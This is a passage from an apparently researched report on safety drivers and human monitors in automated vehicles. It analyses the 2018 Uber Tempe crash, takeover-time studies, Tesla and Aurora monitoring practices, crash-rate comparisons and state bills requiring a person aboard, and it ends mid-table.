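| 2.5 | 165 ft | Volvo's own warning, which Uber had switched off, would have sounded | Hits her at about 25 mph |
| 2.0 | 132 ft | Herzberg becomes visible on the car's video | Hits her at about 37 mph |
| 1.2 | 79 ft | Software registers an emergency | Hits her before braking begins |
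| 0.2 | 13 ft | Alarm sounds | Hits her before braking begins |

The operator had a reasonable chance of stopping only by watching the road, because the alarm came too late to act on. Even if it had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, someone who needed 1.5 seconds to respond could not have reacted in time.

Only some of the assumptions favour the operator. The calculation assumes that full braking is immediate, but also that Herzberg was standing still. She was walking and might have cleared the car's path if it had slowed enough. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would reduce the stopping distance to about 173 feet.

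The least certain assumption is when a person would have noticed Herzberg. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car toward an officer in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and the driver saw the officer when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. A city lighting report quoted by Voice Media Group (2019) put the distance at 1,700 feet, even without headlights. These figures show how far away someone could see a pedestrian, but the police driver was going 5 mph in a visibility test. The car's video does not show Herzberg until about 2 seconds before impact, though investigators who visited at the same hour found that visibility was much better than in the video. The National Academies also warn that drivers take longer to detect a hazard and react in the dark. An operator who noticed Herzberg at 243 feet could have taken up to 2.2 seconds to react and still have stopped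 in time by braking at 0.7 g.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, put the figure at 1.8 seconds in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds available. This understates the time, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. At the braking rate police measured, an operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds after the curve before braking.

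Unlike a driver, a supervisor also needs time to realise that the car is not going to brake. If the car usually braked at a comfortable 0.3 g, it would have had to start about 3.4 seconds before impact to stop for Herzberg. An operator waiting for it to brake would have had only 0.4 seconds to realise that it had not, before starting her own 1.5-second reaction. On these figures, an attentive operator could have prevented the death, but one who waited half a second past that point for the car to brake would probably have hit Herzberg at a reduced speed.

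Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system alerted Vasquez that it was about to disengage, and she took control 3 seconds later. That was a routine alert, and she might have moved faster in an emergency. If the car had alerted her when its radar first detected Herzberg, even a 3-second response would have put her in control with roughly 170 feet left, which was enough room to stop.

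### What Uber had removed

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. In September and October 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made recording easier, and needing only one operator per car let it run more cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch.

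Volvo had equipped the car with forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Without any driver input, it avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard XC90 with a crash dummy, which the car either avoided or slowed considerably before hitting. Uber solved the interference problem and had Volvo's system running alongside its own by December 2018.

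Uber filmed each operator and banned phone use, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found that 18 operators had broken the ban. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

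The work also gave operators little reason to expect trouble. Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, the company had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. In one of the other four, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, a minor example of an intervention causing harm.

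### The operator's four conditions

Vasquez had the authority to override the driving system. She could disengage it at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob, and Uber had instructed her to do so in an emergency. She had taken over earlier in the trip, which shows that the controls worked. But Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which may have encouraged them to wait.

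The operator had enough time to react only if she was watching the road. Uber's design effectively left her to notice the failure on her own, because the alarm came too late for anyone to act on it.

The operator had a clear view of the road, but the tablet displayed only the route and the car's movement, so she could not tell that the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead. Kratter and Morrison argue that she did not know that Volvo's braking was off or that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks, and that she had never encountered such a pedestrian on this loop. The NTSB found that she understood how the system worked, and she and other operators told its investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's training also included dummies that stepped into the road. She therefore knew that people crossed outside crosswalks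 there or on similar streets, but she may not have known how poorly the car was equipped to handle them.

The operator did not pay enough attention to the road. The NTSB found that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, including 23 looks in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. Even if she noticed everything whenever her eyes were up, P(attends) could not have been above about 0.66, and it was effectively zero during the five seconds that mattered.

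What she was looking at remains in dispute. A streaming service's records show that her account played a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was watching it on her personal phone. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told investigators that the company phone was on the passenger seat and her own was in her purse. The NTSB concluded that she had put her personal phone in the console at the start of the trip. If her lawyers are right, she is less to blame because her job distracted her, but she was no more likely to see Herzberg.

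### What caused the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

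In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts almost all of this analysis but rejects the conclusion. He argues that if people reliably stop watching a machine that seldom fails, Vasquez's inattention was a predictable result of the job Uber gave her, and that Uber had the time, knowledge and resources to prevent it. He suspects that the NTSB followed a tradition in transport safety of naming the last human action before a crash as its cause and treating earlier decisions as background. He cites a 2009 study by Holden, which found that a human was named as the cause in 26 of the 27 NTSB-investigated accidents it examined. He adds that the tradition does not consistently explain even this case, since Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure also came immediately before the collision.

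The NTSB focused on Vasquez, the operator, because an attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened the crash. The same reasoning applies to Volvo's braking, which prevented the collision in most of the simulations, and to better software. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. The evidence supports calling Vasquez's inattention a cause, and probably a necessary one, but it does not show that her inattention was more of a cause than Uber's decisions.

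Green is less convincing when he claims that the operator's looking away had no effect on the outcome. He believes that very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road, because of the darkness, her unexpected crossing and the slower reactions of people who supervise reliable machines. The narrow margins in the timing calculation suggest that this may be true of some supervisors. But an operator who braked slightly too late to stop would still have hit Herzberg at a lower speed, and impact speed strongly affects whether a pedestrian survives.

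He also treats the distraction as inevitable. Laboratory participants miss more failures when automation is consistently reliable, but they still catch some, and gradually losing vigilance is different from arranging something else to look at. Vasquez took a phone from her backpack and put it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began. Her many uneventful laps may well explain why that seemed safe, but she made the choice before that evening's monotony could affect her. The NTSB called her long look down on the previous lap a clear example of deliberate distraction and also described such distraction as a typical effect of complacency, two descriptions that are compatible.

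The NTSB's recommendations, none of which was for operators to concentrate harder, are closer to Green's position than its statement of probable cause is. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and that experts review each application. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to adopt the same measures. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make companies' voluntary safety reports mandatory and to evaluate them, and it asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

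By then, Uber had gone back to two operators in each car, ended action suppression, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023) reports that she could have faced eight years in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) adds that the offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined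 to charge Uber criminally, and the company had settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash.

At the sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash only a matter of time by leaving her there without a second employee. In their earlier motion, Kratter and Morrison had also objected to the standard the grand jury used to judge her. Negligent homicide required a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do in her situation. They argued that prosecutors let the grand jury compare her with someone driving an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with someone supervising an automated one.

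This argument is stronger for brief lapses than for a long distraction. A reasonable supervisor might miss a pedestrian whom a driver would have seen, and the law could sensibly allow for that. But a lapse is not reasonable just because it is common, and Uber had dismissed other operators for using their phones. Because Vasquez took a plea, no jury had to decide the question.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone is often a natural fit for this case. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's analogy reverses the protection, so that the nearest human absorbs the blame and shields the technology and the organisation that built it. Calling someone a moral crumple zone implies both that she receives the blame and that she had little control over what happened.

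The first claim fits Vasquez well. She was the only person prosecutors charged, although the NTSB had found failures throughout Uber's testing programme. Uber paid a settlement and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, but the company was not prosecuted.

The second claim fits only partly. Vasquez had working brakes, a clear view and probably enough time, and she could have put the phone away. She had much less control over whether a lapse of attention would kill someone. Uber decided that no colleague would sit beside her, that Volvo's automatic emergency braking would stay off and that the car would not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. She was therefore partly to blame, but the criminal case punished only her and not Uber. Someone whose brake pedal did not work, or who was given control too late to act, however closely they watched, would be a clearer example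 of a moral crumple zone.

### What Arizona law required

Arizona did not require Uber to put anyone in the car. An August 2015 executive order allowed automated vehicles on public roads and required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, could direct its movement if necessary. Uber chose to have an operator, Vasquez, in the driver's seat because its system was still experimental and relied on her in emergencies. She lacked one of the four conditions, and the only reason she does not count as a nominal operator is the technicality that no mandate required her presence.

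The governor's second order, issued 17 days before the crash, gave companies a reason to keep someone in the car. A company that tested without a person inside had to state in writing that its vehicles met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that they could reach a minimal risk condition, such as a complete stop, if the driving system failed. A company that tested with a person inside had to follow only the laws that applied to ordinary vehicles. Uber submitted no statement because its cars always carried an operator. Arizona thus treated occupied cars as needing less scrutiny, without considering whether the occupant was likely to pay attention or what would happen if she did not.

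The crash is therefore not an example of a failed mandate, and it cannot show that a well-written one would fail. A law requiring two operators, working emergency brakes or regular checks of the recordings would have changed the conditions that led to Herzberg's death, but one requiring only a person in the driver's seat would not have. In Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, the transport department already interpreted the vehicle code as requiring a driver inside the vehicle. Vasquez would have met that requirement even while she was looking down.

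## Safety drivers and observers in automated vehicles since 2018

After the Tempe crash, Uber added a camera and a second crew member, which make the person in the driver's seat more likely to be watching the road when the system fails. The driver must still realise that the car will not respond, and then act in time. Researchers have studied both steps by having people ride in automated cars, usually simulated ones, and giving them a reason to take over.

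### Takeover time

Takeover time is the time between a reason to intervene, such as an alert or a hazard on the road, and the driver braking, steering or pressing a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

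Part of that range reflects how urgent the situation was, so the figures measure how quickly people chose to take over as well as how quickly they could. People braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average in one experiment, while those given a 60-second countdown in another took about 20 seconds. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when little was at stake.

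An average also doesn't show the slow responses, which are the ones that end in a crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose one driver's takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. Half of her takeovers take less than 2.4 seconds, but one in twenty takes more than 5.5 seconds and one in a hundred nearly 8. A three-second warning, though longer than her average, would come too late about a third of the time. At 65 mph, a truck travels roughly 260 feet in 2.7 seconds and more than 500 in 5.5.

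Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread of takeover times rises with the mean (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver tend to delay the slowest responses even more. The table gives the average effect of several conditions, from studies that compared them directly. The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
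|---|---|
| Driver is holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Driver had her eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Driver is doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Car gives an alert, compared with no alert | −0.58 s |
| Driver has already taken over once in the experiment | −1.00 s |
| Alert uses sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

Another review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and estimates a much larger benefit from an alert, a 65 percent reduction in take-over time. Both reviews found that alerts help, but a test driver often has to manage without one, as the Tempe operator in effect did. Only 34 of the 520 average take-over times that Zhang and colleagues analysed came from conditions with no alert, so this research mostly measures how people respond to alerts.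 Only five of their 129 studies used a real car, and they could not analyse the effect of a long, dull trip because too few studies recorded how long people had been riding.

### Looking without understanding

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Volvo Cars engineers Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automated car gave no alert and did not respond to the obstacle, so the driver had to deal with it.

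Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 39 percent.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act, presumably because the car had handled everything until then. Even with perfect visual attention, P(catch) on that track could not have exceeded about 0.72. The Tempe operator would have been far better off watching the road, but this experiment suggests that watching would not have guaranteed a response.

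A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, provides similar evidence. It compared manual driving with supervising a car that steers itself and allows the driver to let go of the wheel. Apart from one isolated result that may have been due to chance, automation did not reliably change how soon people first looked at a pedestrian hazard. But they began to brake or steer significantly later when supervising, with less time left before a collision. Most people driving manually acted before the hazard fully developed, while supervisors more often reacted only afterward.

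Trained test drivers may do better than the participants in the takeover studies. They expect faults because finding them is part of the job. Participants were also one second faster at their second takeover, and training gives test drivers that experience safely. But the benefit may fade if the car then drives for months without a serious mistake, because the driver may come to expect none.

### California's rules for test drivers

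California has written some of these demands into law. Section 38750 of its Vehicle Code allows a company to test an automated vehicle on public roads with a driver who holds the right class of licence and is employed or authorised by the manufacturer. The driver must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be able to take manual control immediately if the technology fails or another emergency arises. The original testing rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), from 2014, also required companies to teach test drivers what the system could and could not do, and to give them practice in recovering from dangerous situations.

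The DMV also issues permits for testing with nobody aboard, so California does not require a driver in every automated vehicle. In August 2026 it extended testing to heavy trucks. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

The statute gives a test driver authority by requiring her to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take immediate control, and training gives her some of the information she needs. The statute sets no minimum warning time for test vehicles, and the driver must be ready at once however little notice she gets. It also imposes a duty to monitor but does not specify how a company should make sure she pays attention. The Tempe operator would have met the requirements on seating and control and broken only the duty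 to monitor.

### Cameras, shifts and second crew members

Of the ways companies can enforce the duty to monitor, cameras have the most direct evidence. Holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, and a car at 45 mph travels 88 feet in that time. A camera may save that distance if it stops drivers from picking up phones. The Volvo reminders show that prompts can keep people looking ahead. But a camera that tracks gaze would not have flagged the 21 drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle. A camera also achieves little if it only stores video, as Uber's did.

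Limits on shift length probably help less, because vigilance declines so early, and the Volvo drivers crashed after only 30 minutes. Regular breaks should help more, but someone else has to watch the road during them, which is an argument for a second person.

If each of two people watches the road 60 percent of the time, and their lapses are independent, at least one of them is watching

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

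or 84 percent of the time. In practice their lapses are unlikely to be independent. The same empty highway bores both of them, they may talk to each other, and each may rely on the other to watch. If only one has a brake pedal, the other must call out a warning and wait for her to respond. At Tempe, a shout from a colleague could have used up much of the few seconds available. A second person still helps if she discourages the driver from using a phone, which may be her most valuable effect, though controlled evidence on crew size is scarce.

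Companies can also save money by using smaller crews, as Uber could when it moved from two operators to one. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports a wrongful-termination lawsuit by Javier Medrano, a former operational manager in Tesla's testing programme in Houston, who alleges that the programme was severely understaffed. No court has yet tested the allegation.

### Tesla's safety monitors

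Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a company "safety monitor" in each car. The monitor sat in the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals. According to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, the monitor had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. In California, Tesla's service needs a person behind the wheel (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

A stop button gives a safety monitor only limited control. Fortune (2025) describes a video from the opening day in which a robotaxi hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and then appeared to cross a double yellow line. The monitor would have needed to steer to correct the mistake. She could have stopped the car, but stopping in an oncoming lane might have been more dangerous than letting it continue.

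Tesla kept its crash descriptions confidential for most of a year before releasing them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises all 17, which date from July 2025 to March 2026. All happened in Austin with a monitor present, 14 of them at 9 mph or less. In seven, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward. In one, a dog ran into the Tesla's path, and in another, a car reversed toward it. In a further crash, the Tesla ran over uneven pavement, punctured a tyre and touched a curb as it pulled over.

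It seems a monitor might have prevented five of the crashes. Cars driving themselves hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck, all at speeds low enough for a monitor to react if she could see the obstacle. From the passenger seat, she often could not see it well. The car that hit the tow truck scraped it with its left mirror, on the far side from her, and the pole and the curb were hit in reverse. None of the summaries mentions a monitor pressing the stop button.

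These accounts come from Tesla, and they are not always consistent. Electrek (2026) noticed that the written description in a later filing said the car had stopped before another vehicle reversed into it, while a separate field recorded the Tesla as "backing". The records also omit crashes that monitors prevented, so they cannot show how often monitors helped.

In the remaining two crashes, a person was driving remotely. In July 2025 a car would not move, so its monitor asked for support. An employee took control remotely, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another remote driver took over at a monitor's request and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel both times, which conflicts with the usual account of where monitors sat.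 If Engadget is right, each monitor had a brake pedal and did not use it in time; otherwise, each had only the buttons.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five Tesla crashes under remote driving by November 2026. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. Motorhead found no similar crash in more than 2,700 reports from the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. A remote driver has full authority over the car but takes over in the middle of a difficult situation and sees it only through cameras. These crashes show that a person can do harm by intervening, although the driving system had already failed to handle the situation.

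### Aurora's observer

Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, with an observer in the back of the cab on some trips. Less than three weeks later, it moved the observer to the driver's seat. Aurora's chief executive wrote on 16 May that PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for someone in that seat because of "certain prototype parts" in the vehicle (Urmson 2025, *Updating Our Driverless Operations*). Urmson added that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that Aurora's system would do all the driving, including pulling over to a safe place.

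Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* reports that observers could switch to manual driving to complete a trip after bad weather had forced the truck to the side of the highway. An Aurora spokesperson told Trucking Dive that observers were there to help the truck recover once it had pulled over, but had no part in deciding whether it should. The observer's driving duties therefore began only after the truck had reached a minimal risk condition by itself.

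Unlike Tesla's monitor, Aurora's observer sat within reach of a full set of driving controls, but her job did not include using them while the truck was moving. In its statement, Aurora defined her duties but did not say whether the truck would have responded if she had pressed the brake in an emergency. Neither Aurora nor PACCAR, which declined to comment, explained how someone who would not operate the truck made its prototype parts safer. She may have reassured the manufacturer, or protected it from criticism if a part failed, even if no one expected her to prevent a crash.

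Aurora has since tried to remove the role by switching to trucks that need nobody in the cab. It introduced this second generation, built on tractors from another manufacturer, International, in July 2026. A roadside specialist may ride in the back on longer routes, but a spokeswoman quoted in Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) said these employees were "not observers" and would not monitor the truck's performance. PACCAR's chief executive said the same month that his company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). At that point Aurora had 25 trucks in operation, and only a handful were the new model.

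The observer's move to the front of the cab makes Aurora's safety record harder to interpret. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* reports nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Only about 6,000 of those miles came before the move, so someone probably sat behind the wheel for many of the rest. If the observers never intervened, the miles are a fair test of the software, but the observers' presence matters when the miles are used as evidence about an empty cab.

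### Vehicles with nobody aboard

Tesla began removing monitors from its cars on 22 January 2026, which allows a rough comparison of crash rates with and without them. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an Electrek estimate that Tesla's service had recorded 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles up to about that time, or one every 57,000 miles. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles without a monitor through September 2026, or about one every 83,000 miles.

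The cars crashed less often per mile after the monitors left, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If crashes occur independently, the 14 earlier crashes are consistent with a true rate between one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000 miles. For the 24 later crashes, the range is one per 56,000 to one per 130,000 miles. The software, the cities and perhaps the way of counting miles had also changed. Driverless crashes have since risen from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, though some of that increase may reflect more driving.

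Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, leaves even less for an onboard person to do, because it has no steering wheel. It began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, and the federal safety regulator said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes after two months. It is hard to judge the car's safety from that total without knowing the mileage.

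Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on what counts as a crash. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) cites Tesla's estimate that a typical driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which means the monitored robotaxis crash about four times as often. But robotaxi companies must report contacts that a private driver might never mention, such as a pedicab clipping a mirror. Fault also matters. According to the newsletter EVwire, another driver hit a stationary Tesla in both driverless crashes that Tesla reported for June 2026. DSHR's Blog argues that robotaxis should instead be compared with taxi drivers. A New York study found that taxi and livery drivers crash a third less often than other drivers, which would raise the gap from fourfold to sixfold.

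Waymo has a much longer record. EVXL reports that by early 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no driver or monitor aboard and no car following behind. Waymo compares its injury crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and reports far fewer. Injuries are a better basis for comparison than minor contacts because people report them more consistently. But Waymo produces the comparison itself and has to estimate how many human crashes are never reported to the police. Its cars also haven't driven far enough to support firm conclusions about deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only two or three deaths over that distance.

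Waymo's record shows that a mature system can operate on a large scale without an onboard driver. It does not rule out that a driver would make such a system safer, and it is even weaker evidence that drivers add nothing to newer systems. Companies put backup drivers in the vehicles they trust least, so raw comparisons of crash rates understate how much those drivers help. Suppose a new system would crash 40 times per million miles on its own, and test drivers reduce that to 20. If a mature system with nobody aboard crashes 10 times per million miles, the vehicles with drivers crash twice as often, even though the drivers prevent half of the crashes their vehicles would otherwise have.

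It is better to compare the same system before and after the company removes its driver. Waymo tested in Austin for six months with a driver and six months without one before it opened there, according to Electrek. Nuro, which supplies the driving system for Uber's new Lucid robotaxis, removed the drivers from its tests in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, as GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports. But a company removes the driver when it believes the software has improved, so this comparison is also biased against the driver. Engineers can also replay each of the driver's interventions in simulation to estimate what the car would have done without it. This method counts the crashes the driver prevented, as long as the simulated traffic behaves realistically.

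A company could measure more reliably how many crashes safety drivers prevent by running the same software on the same roads and assigning drivers to vehicles at random. If vehicles without drivers crashed 12 times per million miles, as Tesla's did, and drivers prevented half of those crashes, each group would need to cover about 4 million miles to detect the difference reliably. That is twice the distance Tesla's driverless cars had covered by September 2026. A company confident enough to run half its vehicles without drivers would have little commercial reason to pay for drivers in the rest.

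## Bills and ordinances requiring a person in automated trucks and taxis

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents many American truck drivers, has asked state legislatures to require a person in every automated truck. Legislators have often agreed, but governors have not. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Gavin Newsom of California and Jared Polis of Colorado, both Democrats, have each vetoed two of these "driver-in" bills.

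### The Teamsters' campaign

California's legislature passed AB 316 in 2023 and the nearly identical AB 2286 in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. In his message vetoing AB 316, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), he called the bill unnecessary because the state's DMV already had the power to regulate heavy automated trucks and would soon publish draft rules.

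California's AB 33 (2025) would have banned vehicles without a human operator from delivering goods directly to a home or business, with a fine of up to $25,000 for each violation (LegiPlex, *California Assembly Bill AB33 Compare Versions*, 2025). Amendments in April 2025 removed an exemption for restaurant meals. In May 2026, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) wrote that no state allowing driverless vehicles required a person to stay in them, so AB 33 had evidently not become law by then.

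Governor Jared Polis vetoed Colorado's first bill requiring a driver in automated commercial vehicles, HB25-1122, in 2025. Its successor, HB26-1286, passed the House by 59 votes to 4 and the Senate by 27 to 8. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) summarises the bill "as enacted", but the history on the same page records that Polis vetoed it on 28 May 2026. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the session had already ended.

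Similar bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025. The next year, the Alaska House passed one unanimously, but it stalled in the Senate. In Minnesota, a House committee could not agree on a bill that would have required a human operator while the state worked out its policy, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026). City councillors in Boston and Minneapolis have proposed similar rules for robotaxis. Texas instead allows an automated vehicle to operate with or without a person aboard under SB 2807, provided it can reach a minimal risk condition when its driving system fails.

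The Teamsters have had more success blocking bills than passing them. In *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026), a Teamsters spokesman promises to block any "dangerous" bill that lacks a human operator requirement. Labour groups had already defeated proposals favourable to the industry in at least eight states that year.

On 5 August 2026 the California Teamsters sued over the DMV's new rules, which let companies apply to test and eventually deploy driverless heavy trucks. According to Jenkins, the union alleges that the DMV did not properly evaluate the economic effects or give the public enough opportunity to comment. The industry association called the suit a "last-ditch attempt" to undermine the DMV's authority. DiFeliciantonio (2026) notes in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that the suit could leave the state's next governor to balance labour's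 concerns against a priority of the technology industry.

These are complaints about procedure, so a victory would not require a driver in any truck. It would presumably restore the DMV's earlier rules, which excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. For a while, companies could not test heavy trucks even with a driver at the wheel, a stricter rule than the mandate the union had asked for.

### What the truck bills would have required

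The California Legislature's *Vehicles* (2024), the final text of AB 2286, lists both public safety and job security among its aims. It would have barred automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from public roads without a "human safety operator" physically aboard. The bill defines this operator as a person who is operating the vehicle, is "trained in operating and shutting off the vehicle", and has the usual qualifications for driving it.

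That definition does not require the operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road or intervene. Her training implies that she has some way of shutting the vehicle off, but the bill does not stop her employer from punishing her for using it. It also has no requirements for minimum warning time, displays, attention checks or maximum shift length. During tests, the existing Vehicle Code would still have required a driver to sit in the driver's seat and monitor the vehicle. That duty does not extend to trucks with a permit for ordinary commercial service, and AB 2286 did not add a monitoring duty for them.

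The Vehicle Code fills some of the other gaps. Before the DMV approves an automated vehicle for ordinary service, the manufacturer must certify that an operator can easily disengage the driving system and can take over by braking, accelerating or steering. An indicator must show when the system is engaged. If the system detects a failure, it must alert the operator and either require her to take control or be able to stop when she doesn't. These provisions give her working controls and some information, but the alert covers only failures the system has detected, and the code sets no minimum warning time.

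Colorado's HB26-1286, *Concerning a requirement that a commercial motor vehicle have a human present*, is more demanding than AB 2286. It covers trucks of 26,001 pounds or more and requires someone with the right commercial driver's licence to be in the cab, "prepared to intervene". That person must monitor the truck's performance and intervene when necessary to avoid illegal or unsafe driving. An operator who slept through the trip would meet AB 2286's literal definition about as well as an alert one, but the trip would be illegal under the Colorado bill.

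HB26-1286 requires the operator to sit in the driver's seat only when the truck carries hazardous materials. The more natural reading is therefore that other operators may sit elsewhere, though a court might hold that an operator who cannot reach the brake is not prepared to intervene. An operator in the passenger seat would be in much the same position as Tesla's safety monitors, possibly without their stop button, since the bill does not require one.

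A duty to monitor is also hard to enforce before something goes wrong. A police officer can see whether the cab is empty, but not whether the person in it has been paying attention for the last hour. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and doubles with each further conviction. It falls on the "person" who uses the driving system, and the bill does not say whether that means the trucking company or its operator. If prosecutors read it as the operator, the provision would mostly punish operators after a crash. Minnesota's HF 3810 is clearer about who is liable. According to track.mn's summary, it would require a licensed operator in the driver's seat and make the truck's owner criminally liable for running it without one.

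The table compares these bills with two Minnesota amendments and a federal bill.

| Proposal | Where the person sits | What she must do or be able to do | Warning | Attention and hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2286 | Anywhere in the vehicle | Be trained to operate it and shut it off | None beyond the Vehicle Code | No provision |
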